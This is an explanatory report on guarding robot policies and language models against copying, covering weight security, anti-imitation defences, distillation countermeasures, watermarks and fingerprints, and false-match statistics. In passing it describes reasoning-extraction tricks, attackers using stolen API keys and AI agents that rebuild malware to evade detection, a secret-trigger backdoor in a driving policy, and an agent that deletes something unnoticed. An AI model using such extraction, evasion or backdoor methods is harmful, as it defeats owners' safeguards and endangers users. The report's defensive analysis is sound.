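Some arguments for protection don't depend on the owner's profits. Anthropic warns that governments could use distilled models that lack safeguards for military purposes or mass surveillance, and that the danger grows if a copier releases the weights publicly. Amir and colleagues mention possibly unsafe misuse of robot policies as a reason to detect unauthorised copies. For example, a copied driving policy might injure a pedestrian if it runs without the separate system that checks each proposed path.

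But a company that trained its own policy and left out the safety system puts the pedestrian in the same danger. A rule requiring a safety system in every driverless car would cover both that company and one that copied its policy from someone else. It would also cover an owner who sold an unsafe original, while ownership rights would protect that owner. For most robots, the danger is a better argument for safety rules than for a right against copying.

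The argument is harder to answer when a single use of a copy could do great harm. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a safety rule that a court applies afterwards comes too late. Making such a model slower and more expensive to reproduce benefits everyone. How much it helps depends on how soon other developers would reach the same ability on their own, and whether they would install safeguards. The benefit does not depend on who owns the model, so it would also justify guarding a dangerous model that its developer was happy to give away.

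Stronger secrecy can make products less safe. The legal scholar Kapczynski describes how companies have come to claim almost any confidential information as a trade secret, and how these claims hinder laws that require them to disclose information such as the ingredients of cigarettes. An owner could use the same claim to keep a regulator from examining a robot's policy or its test failures. Morten, another legal scholar, notes that researchers have mostly studied whether trade secrecy works for the companies that hold the secrets, and argues that they should also consider users and investors. A factory worker who stands next to a robot has an interest in knowing how often its policy failed in tests, which may conflict with the owner's wish for secrecy.

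### What protection costs the owner

An owner who protects a policy spends money and loses some sales. The illustrative figures give a rough idea of how much is worth spending. A copy costs the owner of the 36-month policy $24 million, so a measure that lowers the chance of being copied from 50% to 25% is worth up to a quarter of that, or $6 million. If the measure is an identity check that drives away 5% of sales, it costs about $1.8 million in lost margin, plus the cost of running it.

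Locking down the servers that store the weights can slow the owner's engineers but hardly affects customers, whereas limits on queries or output affect every customer. A watermark can also affect how well a policy performs. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on robot policies, their watermark changed the task success rate by at most a few percentage points. That may be acceptable in a warehouse where a person can pick up a dropped box, but a surgeon would want a much smaller change.

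Secrecy also causes problems inside a company. Engineers who can't see each other's work repeat each other's mistakes, and researchers are harder to recruit if they can't publish. The owner also loses improvements that outsiders might have contributed. As and colleagues made their training code public, for example, so anyone who finds a better setting can tell them about it.

Owners will sometimes spend more on protection than is good for the public. The owner in the example would pay up to $24 million to prevent copying that was otherwise certain, even though customers would have saved $18 million of that through lower prices. The copier might spend up to another $4 million to get around the protection. Neither expense produces a better trained policy. A law against breaking into servers can reduce this waste, because an owner who can rely on it needs fewer security measures. A law against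 learning from a robot's visible behaviour would reduce spending on security by less, since owners can do little to hide that behaviour anyway, and it would deprive customers of the lower prices.

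## Whether copying can be prevented

Delaying a copy can be worth a lot of money. In the earlier example of a policy that stays valuable for 36 months, each extra month before the copy appears adds $0.8 million to the owner's profit. An owner can try to delay copying by guarding the weights and by making the policy's behaviour harder to learn from. Guarding the weights is much easier on the owner's servers than inside a robot in someone else's building. In experiments, making behaviour harder to learn from has worked against some copiers, mostly those who know little or use a simple method.

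### Weights on a server

Encryption protects stored weights, because a thief who takes a disk or a backup can't read them without the key. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the policy, so anyone who controls that computer may be able to read them from its memory. Some processors reduce this risk by keeping the memory encrypted too and releasing the key only to software the policy's owner has approved. An administrator can then run the policy without seeing its weights, unless the processor has a flaw.

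Insiders are harder to stop because engineers need to use the policy to improve it, but few of them need the weights file itself. The owner can let most engineers run the policy through an interface that returns only actions, and can require two people to approve any export of the weights.

The owner can also limit how fast data leaves the servers. At 1 megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to send out a one-terabyte language model, which gives the owner time to notice. OpenVLA, a robot model with about 7 billion weights, takes up roughly 14 gigabytes and could be sent out in about four hours, and a CartPole network is small enough to email. This defence suits large language models much better than small controllers.

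In 2024, the research organisation RAND published a scale of five security levels for model weights. Each level describes the most capable thief that the security should usually stop.

| Level | Most capable thief it should usually stop |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | An amateur |
| 2 | A professional who makes a moderate effort or has no particular target |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider |
| 4 | A leading state agency, in a routine operation |
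| 5 | One of the most capable state agencies, in a top-priority operation |

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced measures to protect the weights against thieves who don't work for a state, which is roughly the third of RAND's security levels. The company expected that its first attempt would "almost certainly not be perfect". RAND doesn't inspect developers, so outsiders mostly rely on what developers disclose about their own security.

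Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes a group, apparently linked to Russian intelligence, that used Claude in its break-ins and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. After several days of reverse engineering, the group had the product's architecture, parts list and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product. The report doesn't describe the theft of a trained policy, but the case shows that a break-in can give a thief much more than a file of weights.

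The same report suggests that defenders have less time than they used to. In one criminal break-in, the attackers used a single stolen developer token to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The Russian-linked group had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild it when they did. An owner who relies on spotting a slow transfer of data needs to be sure that the thief can't first switch off the limit that keeps it slow.

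### Weights inside a machine

Someone who buys a robot can open it and work on it for months. The policy's owner can store the key that decrypts the weights in a tamper-resistant chip, which releases the key only if the robot's software is unaltered. The thief must then defeat the chip, read the memory while the robot is running, or infer the weights from measurements such as the processor's power consumption, all of which take skill and equipment.

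An owner usually installs the same weights in every robot of a given model, so a thief who extracts them from one robot has the policy for all of them. Giving each robot its own key doesn't help, because all the keys unlock the same weights. A chip secure enough for one customer's bank card may therefore be too weak to protect a policy that cost $20 million. This is a good reason to accept Behzadan and Hsu's view that defending a device in a thief's hands is often impractical or too costly.

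Alternatively, a company can keep the policy on a server and send commands to the robot. This works for slow decisions, such as which shelf a warehouse robot should visit next. But a walking robot that needs 50 commands a second has only 20 milliseconds for each, and may fall over if the connection drops. A company could keep the planning on its server and put only the balancing in the robot, so that a thief who opened the robot would get the balancing but not the planning.

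Even if the owner protects the weights perfectly, a buyer can still copy the policy by recording the robot's behaviour. The owner can prevent this only by changing how the robot behaves.

### Taking second-best actions on purpose

Piazza and Behzadan (2021), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)*, proposed that an agent should sometimes choose a slightly worse action to confuse anyone learning from it. The method needs an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. An alternative action â is acceptable if

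Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, â) < ρ

where π(s) is the policy's normal choice and ρ is the largest loss the owner will accept. If the normal action is worth 10 and ρ is 0.1, an action worth 9.95 is acceptable and one worth 9 is not. The agent takes its normal action with probability δ. Otherwise it picks at random from the acceptable alternatives, or takes the normal action if there are none.

The owner then loses at most (1 − δ)ρ per step on average, and at most N(1 − δ)ρ over an episode of N steps. This assumes the estimates are right, and Piazza and Behzadan warn that limiting the estimated loss does not limit the actual loss.

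They tested the method on CartPole and two Atari games, Breakout and Space Invaders. In one CartPole run, the agent took the alternative action at 1,345 of 2,000 steps and still kept the pole up for all ten episodes. The paper lists δ as 0.7 and ρ as 0.01 for this run, but the agent tried to deviate at 1,979 steps, which fits only if the two values are swapped. With δ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.7, the formula allows a loss of about 139 points in a 200-step episode. The agent lost none, evidently because many states in CartPole have two good actions.

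Deviating had a greater effect in Breakout. Ten games lasted 51,686 steps when the agent deviated about half the time with a tight limit on the loss, but only 8,450 when it deviated whenever it could with a looser limit. Game length is not the same as score, but games are short when the player keeps missing the ball. The settings that would confuse a copier most may therefore also be bad for the owner.

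The copier in these tests first learned from recordings and then practised in the game. Copies made from disturbed recordings generally did worse than those made from undisturbed ones, but mainly early in training. This is to be expected, because a copier who can practise with the real rewards will eventually learn which actions are good.

Piazza and Behzadan also estimate that a copier needs about t / δ observations to collect t examples of the normal action, so δ = 0.7 raises the number of observations by 43%. This assumes that the copier can return to the same state until the normal action appears. They separately calculate how many recordings a copier would need to see nearly every possible sequence of normal and alternative actions. An episode of T steps has 2ᵀ such sequences, a 61-digit number when T = 200, but a copier does not need to see them all.

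The main difficulty is that a copier can do well without recovering the normal actions. A copy that exactly reproduces the randomised behaviour, including how often the agent deviates, earns the same return as the agent the customer paid for. If the owner keeps the loss from randomisation small for customers, it is also small for a good copier.

Randomness can still make copying slower. In Foster and colleagues' analysis, behavioural cloning needs many more recordings in the worst case when the original agent acts partly at random. But if the agent usually takes its normal action, a copier with plenty of recordings can train the copy to choose the most common action in each kind of state.

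### Policies that mislead when mixed

Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, found a way to make the copy much worse than the original. The owner trains several policies for the same task, picks one at random at the start of each episode, and follows it to the end. A copier who records many episodes doesn't know which policy produced each one, so behavioural cloning learns a mixture, as if the agent picked a policy at random at every step.

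Such a mixture can be bad even if each policy is good. For example, suppose two squares sit side by side on a grid. From the left square, one policy moves right and then up to the goal. From the right square, the other policy moves left and then up. A copy that mixes them may move back and forth between the two squares.

Training makes such conflicts as harmful as possible. It maximises

J = E[return of the ensemble] − β × E[return of the mixture]

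where β sets how much the owner cares about harming the copy. The owner doesn't need to wait for a thief, because the mixture that a copier with unlimited recordings would learn can be simulated during training.

Zhan and colleagues tested two policies on a 10 × 10 grid, where the agent loses one point per step until it reaches a corner. The table gives average returns. The clones learned from a million recorded steps, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the gap.

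| Policies | Owner's return | Clone's return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pair trained to mislead | −16.24 | −44.27 |
| Ordinary pair, stopped early in training | −16.74 | −16.67 |

The misleading pair made the clone take almost three times as long as the owner's agent. But the best possible policy scores about −9 on average, so the owner's agent also took about 80% longer than necessary. A taxi company couldn't accept detours like that. The owner's agent might lose less time in a task with many equally good routes, but the paper tested only the grid.

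An imitator with memory can get around this defence. The agent follows one policy for a whole episode, so its first few moves help to identify which one. In preliminary tests, Zhan and colleagues gave the imitator a memory, in the form of a recurrent network, and found only a minor difference between the clone and the ensemble. Training either produced good policies that the clone could match or ruined both the ensemble and the clone. They accept that an imitator with a powerful enough network should be able to copy any policy.

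They also left out copiers who practise in the environment, reasoning that this may be expensive. Chen and colleagues' attack, published in the same year, relied on such practice. A copier could also sort the recordings into groups of similar episodes and clone just one group.

### Random answers to impossible queries

A third defence targets copiers who don't know a policy's input ranges. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the owner answer any query outside the valid range with a random action, because refusing to answer would reveal where the range ends. Valid queries still get correct answers, so customers shouldn't notice anything.

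*Stealthy Imitation* searches for states where the original policy is hard to imitate, and the defence exploits this. Random actions are the hardest to imitate, so they draw the search away from the valid range. They can also affect most of the copier's queries. If each of 17 inputs independently has a 90% chance of being in range, only about 17% of queries are valid in every input. Zhuang and colleagues report that the defence "significantly diminishes the effectiveness of the attack".

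A copier who knows about the defence could probably detect it by sending the same query twice. The policies in these tests always give the same action for the same state, so two different answers would reveal that the query was out of range. The owner could respond by always giving the same false answer for a given state. The copier could then query two almost identical states, since a controller normally gives them similar actions and random answers would be far apart. To defeat this test too, the owner would need a decoy policy that gives wrong actions but keeps them similar for similar states.

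This defence protects a policy from an outsider on the network, but hardly at all from a customer. Someone who owns the robot can record its sensors and send only states that really occur. A factory that connects a hosted controller to its own equipment has to know what the inputs mean and what values they take, so it can do the same.

The defence could also be dangerous. A pressure sensor may read outside the expected range because of a real emergency, and a random command to a valve could make the emergency worse. On physical equipment, the owner would have to set a very wide range or send a safe command instead of a random one, and either would weaken the defence.

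### Hiding a language model's reasoning

Developers of commercial language models can hide a model's reasoning, an option that the owner of a robot controller lacks. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported progress in keeping it hidden.

The 90 to 99% cut in harvested data that Anthropic reported in October was a cut in "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many ordinary answers and tool commands distillers still collect.

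*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes three kinds of defence that Anthropic uses against distillation. First, Anthropic restricts who can reuse the records of Claude's reasoning. On some newer models, accounts opened after 31 August can't edit the earlier part of a conversation, which distillers had done to get at the reasoning. Older models also can't read the reasoning of newer ones. Second, classifiers look for attempts to extract reasoning, such as a request to translate it into another language. Third, Anthropic tightens usage limits after repeated attempts and charges for some of the requests it blocks. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack.

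The 90 to 99% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out. The estimate can include only extraction that Anthropic detects, so the true reduction is smaller if some distillers have switched to methods that it misses. Anthropic also admits that it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all the new measures together, and that it doesn't know how long the improvement will last.

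The remaining exchanges could still be useful. If a campaign as large as the one Anthropic attributed to Alibaba lost 99% of its exchanges, it would still have about 288,000, nearly twice as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. A distiller can also go to another developer with weaker defences, which is why Anthropic wants the rest of the industry to adopt defences like its own.

The answers are still useful to a copier when the reasoning is hidden. In a test by Anthropic that 许 reports, a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, while a model trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. The 8.6-point gap matters commercially, but the weaker copy still solved most of the problems. Javaheri and colleagues' experiments suggest that further reinforcement learning could close much of such a gap, although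 they used smaller models and shorter tasks.

OpenAI's figures come from its attacks on its own models. On average, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). O’Shei explains that the newer defences check for reasoning in the commands the model sends to outside tools. If a customer edits an earlier message, the service also discards the reasoning that followed it.

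A success rate of 0.2% is less worrying for distillation than for attacks that may need only one success, such as seeking instructions for a weapon, because a distiller needs a great many. Collecting 100,000 pieces of reasoning would take about 185,000 attempts at the old rate and 50 million at 0.2%, which a developer should find much easier to notice. But the rate applies to the attacks that OpenAI tried. A distiller who discovers a better attack could repeat it until OpenAI finds out, which is roughly what happened in July.

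These defences also affect honest customers. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of permitted requests, but a company whose agents send 100,000 requests a day could still have up to 100 blocked, and may be charged for some of them. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Without it, a customer may find out only after the agent has deleted something.

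Anthropic also gives up income by turning distillers away, since they pay for what they use. It has refused trillions of tokens of traffic, which it describes as meaningful revenue. A developer that is short of money may keep such customers.

Identity checks also have limits, because a distiller can use an honest customer's account. The criminals described in Anthropic's September report stole access keys for AI services from several companies and used one of the keys for about three weeks to carry out further break-ins. A distiller could have used the same key to collect answers.

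### What customers have to see

Hiding a model's reasoning helps prevent copying because copiers badly want it and most customers can do without it. A walking robot's movements can't be hidden in the same way, because the customer needs them. The owner could encrypt the motor commands inside the robot, but a buyer can still estimate them by attaching sensors to the joints.

The owner of a hosted controller might instead try to limit how many actions each customer receives, but honest customers need a lot of them. A warehouse with 100 robots, each receiving 50 commands a second, uses 144 million commands in an eight-hour shift. The largest attack by Zhuang and colleagues used 50 million queries, and the warehouse would use up a daily limit of that size in under three hours. The warehouse's records would cover fewer kinds of situation than queries chosen by a copier, but they would come from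 exactly the work that a rival wants its own robots to do.

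## Whether an owner can prove that a policy is a copy

If a customer trains a rival policy on the warehouse's records, the owner may not find out until a competitor's robots start doing the same work. Good performance does not prove copying, because the competitor could have trained a good policy independently. The owner needs to find something in the suspect policy that a copy would have but an independently trained policy would not, such as a watermark or a fingerprint.

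Direct copying is fairly easy to prove if a court makes the suspect hand over the weights. Two separate training runs practically never produce the same thousands or millions of weights, and a little extra training usually changes them only slightly. Watermarks and fingerprints are meant for owners who can't see the suspect's weights, perhaps because they don't yet have enough evidence to get a court order. They could also help with extracted copies, whose weights differ from the original's.

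### A secret environment

Behzadan and Hsu train one policy in two environments, ordinary CartPole and a small secret one. The secret environment has four states, in which the cart is 5 units from the centre, the pole leans 25 degrees, and neither is moving. These states can't occur in CartPole, because an episode ends long before the cart or the pole gets that far.

| Secret state | Cart position | Pole angle | Correct push | Next state |
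| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −5 | −25° | Right | 2 |
| 2 | −5 | 25° | Left | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | −25° | Right | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 25° | Left | 1 |

The agent earns 1 point for a correct push, which leads to the next state, and loses 1 point for a wrong push, which ends the episode. During training, the agent plays one secret episode after every ten ordinary ones, until it can go round the loop for all 500 steps.

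An examiner tests a suspect policy by feeding it the secret states and adding up the points. The watermarked policy averaged 500 points in both CartPole and the secret environment. Three policies without the watermark, each trained with a different algorithm, also averaged 500 in CartPole, but only 1.4, 2.43 and 2.81 in the secret environment.

The evidence is weaker than the difference in scores suggests. A policy that always acts the same way in the same state makes only four decisions here, however often it goes round the loop. If an independent policy chose its action for each state at random, it would get all four right, and score 500, one time in 16. The real chance is probably lower, since a normal policy pushes towards the side the pole leans to and the loop requires the opposite, but three policies are too few to confirm this. A loop of 20 states would reduce the chance of guessing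 it to about one in a million, but Behzadan and Hsu warn that more complex loops increase the computation needed for training.

The examiner must also be able to replace the suspect's sensor readings with invented ones. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Watermarks for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, point out that a thief could easily recognise the strange environment and falsify the policy's answers. This would not harm the policy's normal performance, which never depends on those answers.

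Customers may dislike this kind of watermark too. Behzadan and Hsu note that someone could use the same technique to make a driving policy do something harmful after a secret sequence of states. They also suggest that a hidden sequence could serve a benign purpose by making an agent stop.

### What happened when someone extracted the policy

Behzadan and Hsu did not test their watermark against fine-tuning, extraction or forgery. In their 2020 paper on extraction, Chen and colleagues put the same kind of secret loop into nine CartPole policies, three trained with each of three algorithms. They then copied the policies with their usual attack, which uses only observations of a policy in its normal environment.

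The copies did as well as the originals in ordinary CartPole. In the secret environment they acted quite differently from the originals and earned different rewards, whichever algorithm the owner had used. The secret states never occur in ordinary CartPole, so the copier's recordings contained no examples of what to do in them. Even a copier who sent random queries would be very unlikely to hit four exact combinations of numbers.

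A watermark in impossible states can therefore reveal stolen weights, but a suspect policy that lacks the watermark may still have been extracted from the original. In the same experiment, some watermarked originals scored lower than others in the secret environment because they act partly at random and a single slip ends the episode. An examiner would have to set a lower pass mark for such policies, which would make a false match more likely.

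### Changed actions in ordinary states

*Temporal Watermarks* uses states that occur in the policy's normal operation. The owner looks for states where the choice of action hardly matters and changes the policy's action there.

1. Run the finished policy and look for a sequence of states in which its action probabilities are fairly even. Check that the agent can take any other action in these states and still finish with a good score.
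2. In each of these states, pick an action other than the policy's favourite and add a bonus to its reward. The bonus was 10 points in CartPole, where a normal step earns 1.
3. Train the policy until it does the task well with the bonuses in place.
4. Run it again from the same starting states and record its new action probabilities, which are the watermark.

The examiner puts the suspect in the first of these states, collects 10,000 actions to estimate its probabilities, and does the same in each later state. The difference between the watermark and the suspect is

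D = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / p′(a))

where p(a) is the watermark's probability for action a, p′(a) is the suspect's, and the sum runs over all actions and all states in the sequence. The suspect counts as a copy if the average D over several sequences is at most 0.5. Suppose the watermarked policy pushes left 70% of the time in some state. A suspect that does the same adds nothing to D, while one that pushes left only 30% of the time adds about 0.34, so two such states are enough to clear it.

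The method recognised 96.7% of watermarked CartPole policies and wrongly matched five of the 120 clean ones (4.2%). In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, it recognised every watermarked policy and wrongly matched 1.6% of clean ones. Light fine-tuning reduced recognition only slightly, to 95% in CartPole and 96.7% in LunarLander. When the owner added the watermark to a finished CartPole policy instead of training with it from the start, fine-tuning reduced recognition more, from 95% to 83%.

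Chen and colleagues did not test this watermark against distillation, which they considered impractical because it needs too much data and computing power. Yet four of the paper's five authors had already extracted CartPole policies. An extracted copy might well pick up this watermark, since a copier's recordings can include the marked states, but nobody has shown that it does.

Taking 10,000 actions in each state is easy in a simulator, but a physical robot would have to return to exactly the same position and speed 10,000 times. The examiner therefore needs a copy of the suspect's software, or an interface that accepts any state.

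### A fingerprint made from disturbances

Tekgul and Asokan's FLARE leaves the policy unchanged, so an owner can use it on one already on sale. It looks for a small disturbance, or mask, that when added to almost any input makes the original policy choose wrong actions. Copies should then make the same wrong choices, while independent policies should not.

Let L(s + r) be −log of the probability that a policy, after mask r has changed state s, still gives to the action it would have chosen without the mask. L is large when the mask makes the policy abandon that action. Tekgul and Asokan choose the mask that maximises

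L_original(s + r) − L_independent(s + r)

with no input changing by more than 0.05. The subtracted term is an average over five independent policies for the same task. An independent policy counts only in states where it would normally choose the same action as the original.

For the test, the examiner lets the suspect play and adds one mask for 40 steps, starting at a random moment. The examiner shows the original policy the same disturbed inputs and calculates the agreement:

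A = (number of steps on which both choose the same action) / 40

If A is at least 0.5, the mask counts as one vote for "stolen", and the verdict is the majority vote of ten masks. The agents in the experiments had four actions, so random choices would agree about 25% of the time.

Tekgul and Asokan trained six original policies for the video games Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. Unmodified copies usually agreed with their originals almost perfectly, and no independent policy received a majority of "stolen" votes. But they tested only 30 independent policies, so the true false-positive rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. To make each original's masks, they also used the independent policies trained with the same algorithm as that original. They therefore didn't test the hardest realistic case, in which an honest rival uses the same algorithm and the owner has never seen the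 rival's policy.

The rule for accepting a mask is also lenient. As the paper defines it, the score for not affecting other policies depends only on the independent policy that agrees least with the original, so a mask can pass even if another independent policy often agrees. The vote matters because single masks did occasionally match an independent policy.

The fingerprint survived fine-tuning in Pong, with agreement of about 90%. In Ms. Pac-Man it narrowly survived for one original and failed for two, but fine-tuning also made the copies of those two play much worse. A thief does better by training the copy to ignore small disturbances, which reduces its agreement in Pong to 4% and leaves it playing as well as before. An owner can largely prevent this in Pong by training the original in the same way before making the masks.

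Tekgul and Asokan also tried Chen and colleagues' extraction attack, but they couldn't get good copies with it, so they didn't test the fingerprint on extracted policies. They see some hope in the finding that disturbances that fool an extracted copy often fool the original too.

Disturbing the suspect policy's inputs also makes it perform worse during the test. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent's score fell by about a fifth of the difference between its normal score and the worst possible score. Such a test would be unsafe on a driverless car in traffic.

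### A watermark that a camera can detect

Amir and colleagues' method, CoNoCo, is for robot policies that act partly at random. At step k, the policy's command is

a_k = μ(o_k) + Σ(o_k) × W_k

where o_k is what the robot observes, μ is the average command in that situation, Σ is the amount of variation the policy allows, and W_k is random noise. Amir and colleagues generate the noise from a secret number and filter it so that most of its energy lies in a secret band of frequencies. Each command, taken alone, has the same probabilities as before. Only the pattern over time is different.

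To check a video, the examiner regenerates the secret noise W and compares it with the robot's measured movement G. At each frequency f, the coherency is

C(f) = S_WG(f) / √(S_WW(f) × S_GG(f))

S_WW and S_GG are the strengths of the noise and the movement at that frequency, and S_WG measures how much they vary together. The size of C lies between 0 and 1, like a correlation. If the robot's inertia shrinks a vibration to a tenth of its size, S_WG falls to a tenth and S_GG to a hundredth. The square root of S_GG also falls to a tenth, so C stays the same. The examiner can therefore detect the noise without knowing the robot's mass or friction, as long as both stay roughly constant.

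The robot's ordinary movements and the camera's errors do weaken the signal. If R is the strength of the watermark relative to everything else in the movement, then

|C|² = R / (R + 1)

The coherency is about 0.71 when R = 1 and about 0.30 when R = 0.1. The examiner averages the coherency over the secret band, and tries a range of possible command rates because the camera and the robot don't share a clock.

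Fifty seconds of motion-capture data were enough for reliable detection on a real wheeled robot. Detection from video was nearly perfect for a simulated pendulum and a simulated two-legged runner, but the simulator rendered the video and the camera always had a clear view, whereas a robot in a busy warehouse is hidden much of the time by shelves and people.

The researchers compared 40 or 100 marked runs of a policy with the same number of unmarked runs of that policy. That is enough to show that the signal is detectable, but far too few to establish a very low false-positive rate. They also tested whether a watermark would go undetected when checked with the wrong secret number, and CoNoCo passed. A simpler watermark made of a few sine waves was just as easy to detect but failed this test, so it could show that a robot carried a watermark but not whose it was.

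Evidence is mixed on whether a thief can remove the watermark without damaging the policy. Amir and colleagues argue that filtering out the secret band also damages the policy, and demonstrate this with an artificial signal that has 60% of its content in the band. But they advise owners to choose a band that the policy hardly uses, and filtering such a band would do little damage. Liu and colleagues tested a comparable watermark, a sine wave added to a robot's commands, and found that a filter cut its detection score by about 90% while changing the robot's movement only slightly.

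A thief who has the weights can remove the mark without a filter. Separate code generates the noise while the robot runs, so the thief can replace that code and get an unmarked policy. CoNoCo also can't mark a deterministic policy. It suits an owner who supplies the policy as a sealed package and wants to recognise it in use, for example in the roadside checks that Amir and colleagues propose.

### Newer marks for robots and language-model agents

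Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a watermark for vision-language-action models and similar robot policies, which generate each short sequence of movements from random numbers. The owner replaces some of these numbers with secret ones that have the same distribution. An examiner who has the original model can work backwards from the motor commands to the numbers that probably produced them, even when the robot uses only 7 of the model's 32 outputs.

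With this method, an owner can give each licensee a different key and so find out whose copy is being resold. With 16 recorded task attempts, the right key always ranked first among 33. The watermark was also detectable every time at a threshold meant to allow 1% false positives, although the actual false-positive rate was 2.4% in one of the four set-ups.

The watermark survived fine-tuning but not extraction. When the researchers trained new policies on the marked policy's actions, detection fell to chance. They then tried a more repetitive version that adds the same bias whenever the robot is in a similar state. Copies learned this version, with detection scores of 0.74 to 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a pattern that a copy can learn is also easier for a thief to find, and this version allows far fewer keys.

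Language-model agents produce another kind of evidence, a log of actions such as searching, opening files and running programs. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms in which about 83% revealed only these final actions, so an owner could not check for a watermark in the wording of the agent's reasoning. The paper's method makes some actions slightly more likely, depending on a secret key and the previous few actions. For instance, after searching and opening a file, the agent might run the tests a little more often than it otherwise would.

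An and colleagues check each short run of actions separately, which makes it possible to look for the watermark in incomplete logs. If the pattern depends on the three previous actions, a missing entry spoils at most four runs. Some earlier watermarks tie the pattern to the step number, so one missing entry misaligns every later step. An and colleagues report reliable detection on several sets of agent tasks.

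*Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark designed to pass to extracted copies. It is for systems in which one agent assigns subtasks to others. When several agents could do a subtask about equally well, the watermark determines which one gets it. A copier who trains on the assignments should learn these marked choices along with the useful ones. Zhang and colleagues report that cloned policies inherit the watermark, and that the owner can verify it with up to 90% of the log erased. However, a thief who suspects a watermark could try to remove it by shuffling assignments among equally good agents, which should reduce performance only slightly.

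The table compares the methods for control tasks and robots.

| Method | What the examiner must be able to do | Fine-tuning | Extraction | Forgery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secret CartPole loop | Feed the suspect impossible states | Not tested | Copies lost the watermark | Not tested |
| Changed actions in ordinary states | Put the suspect in chosen states, thousands of times if it acts at random | Mostly survived light fine-tuning | Not tested | Not tested |
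| FLARE | Disturb the suspect's inputs while it runs, and query the original | Survived, or the copy became much worse; special training removed it in Pong | Not tested | Forged masks mostly failed |
| CoNoCo | Film the robot | Not tested | Not tested | Wrong keys failed; no deliberate forgery tested |
| Secret random numbers in robot models | Run the suspect, record its motor commands, and use the original model | Survived | Copies lost the watermark | Random guesses and a simple search failed |

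For extracted robot policies, comparing how the suspect policy and the original act is much simpler and may be more promising. Chen and colleagues' extracted copies acted far more like the originals than separately trained policies did, and a likeness that close is evidence of copying even without a watermark. The comparison would be weaker against a copier who wants only a high return and trains the copy further in the environment, because further training can replace the original's arbitrary choices with others that are just as good.

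### How often a match is wrong

Suppose an owner tests 1,000 policies on the market, and one of them is a copy. The test always detects a copy, and wrongly matches an independent policy 0.1% of the time. The owner should expect one correct match and about one false match among the other 999. A company whose policy matches is therefore about as likely to be innocent as guilty, even though the test is right 99.9% of the time.

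In general, the probability that a matching policy is a copy is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the probability that it was a copy before the test, d is the share of copies the test recognises, and f is the false-positive rate. The table assumes d = 1. Its last column is for an owner who already has some reason for suspicion, for example because the suspect bought several of the owner's robots and launched a similar product soon afterwards.

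| False-positive rate | Chance that a match is right: one copy among 1,000 policies | Chance that a match is right: 10% suspicion beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.2% (changed actions in CartPole) | 2% | 73% |
| 1% | 9% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A match that is quite convincing against one suspect can thus be nearly worthless when it comes from a search of the whole market. Owners should look for other evidence before testing. If they do search the market, they should treat a match as a reason to investigate.

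Repeating the test removes only some false matches. If a robot matched because of a bad recording, a second recording will probably clear it. But an independent policy that happens to share the original's quirk will match every time. A second test helps then only if it measures something unrelated to that quirk.

Measuring a very low false-positive rate is also hard. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would have to test about 3,000 independent policies and find no false matches. Researchers can easily train 3,000 CartPole policies, but there aren't 3,000 commercial walking policies to test.

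Watermarks with secret keys have an advantage here because the examiner can try thousands of wrong keys on the suspect policy itself, without training another policy. If the owner's key scores higher than 999 random ones, the chance of that happening by luck is about one in 1,000. An and colleagues use this approach, and Liu and colleagues tried 1,024 wrong keys on recordings of a marked policy. The wrong keys rarely scored above 12, while the right key scored about 39. Liu and colleagues estimate from the shape of the distribution that only one wrong key in a billion would pass a stricter threshold, but that is an extrapolation far beyond the 1,024 keys they tried. The estimate also excludes systematic errors like the one that raised the false-positive rate to 2.4% in one of their set-ups.

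### Forged claims and dated registration

A dishonest accuser can try many keys on an innocent company's policy until one matches. If one wrong key in 1,000 passes the threshold, trying 1,000 random keys gives a 63% chance of at least one match. Fingerprints can be forged in a similar way. Tekgul and Asokan tested this by searching for masks while ignoring whether they also affected other policies. Within the normal size limit, the forged masks succeeded against only one of the original policies, which played Pong. Some other false claims succeeded with larger masks.

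Registering in advance prevents most of this. Before selling the policy, the owner computes a cryptographic hash (a short code that practically no other file would produce) of a file containing the weights, the keys or masks, the test procedure and the threshold. The owner deposits the hash with a time-stamping service or another trusted party. The hash reveals nothing useful about the policy. In a later dispute, the owner gives the file to the examiner, who recomputes the hash to confirm that the owner chose the test before the suspect's product existed.

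The examiner also needs to know how many keys the owner registered. An owner with 1,000 registered keys can get a false match in the same way as a forger with 1,000 guesses, unless the examiner sets a stricter threshold to account for the number of keys.

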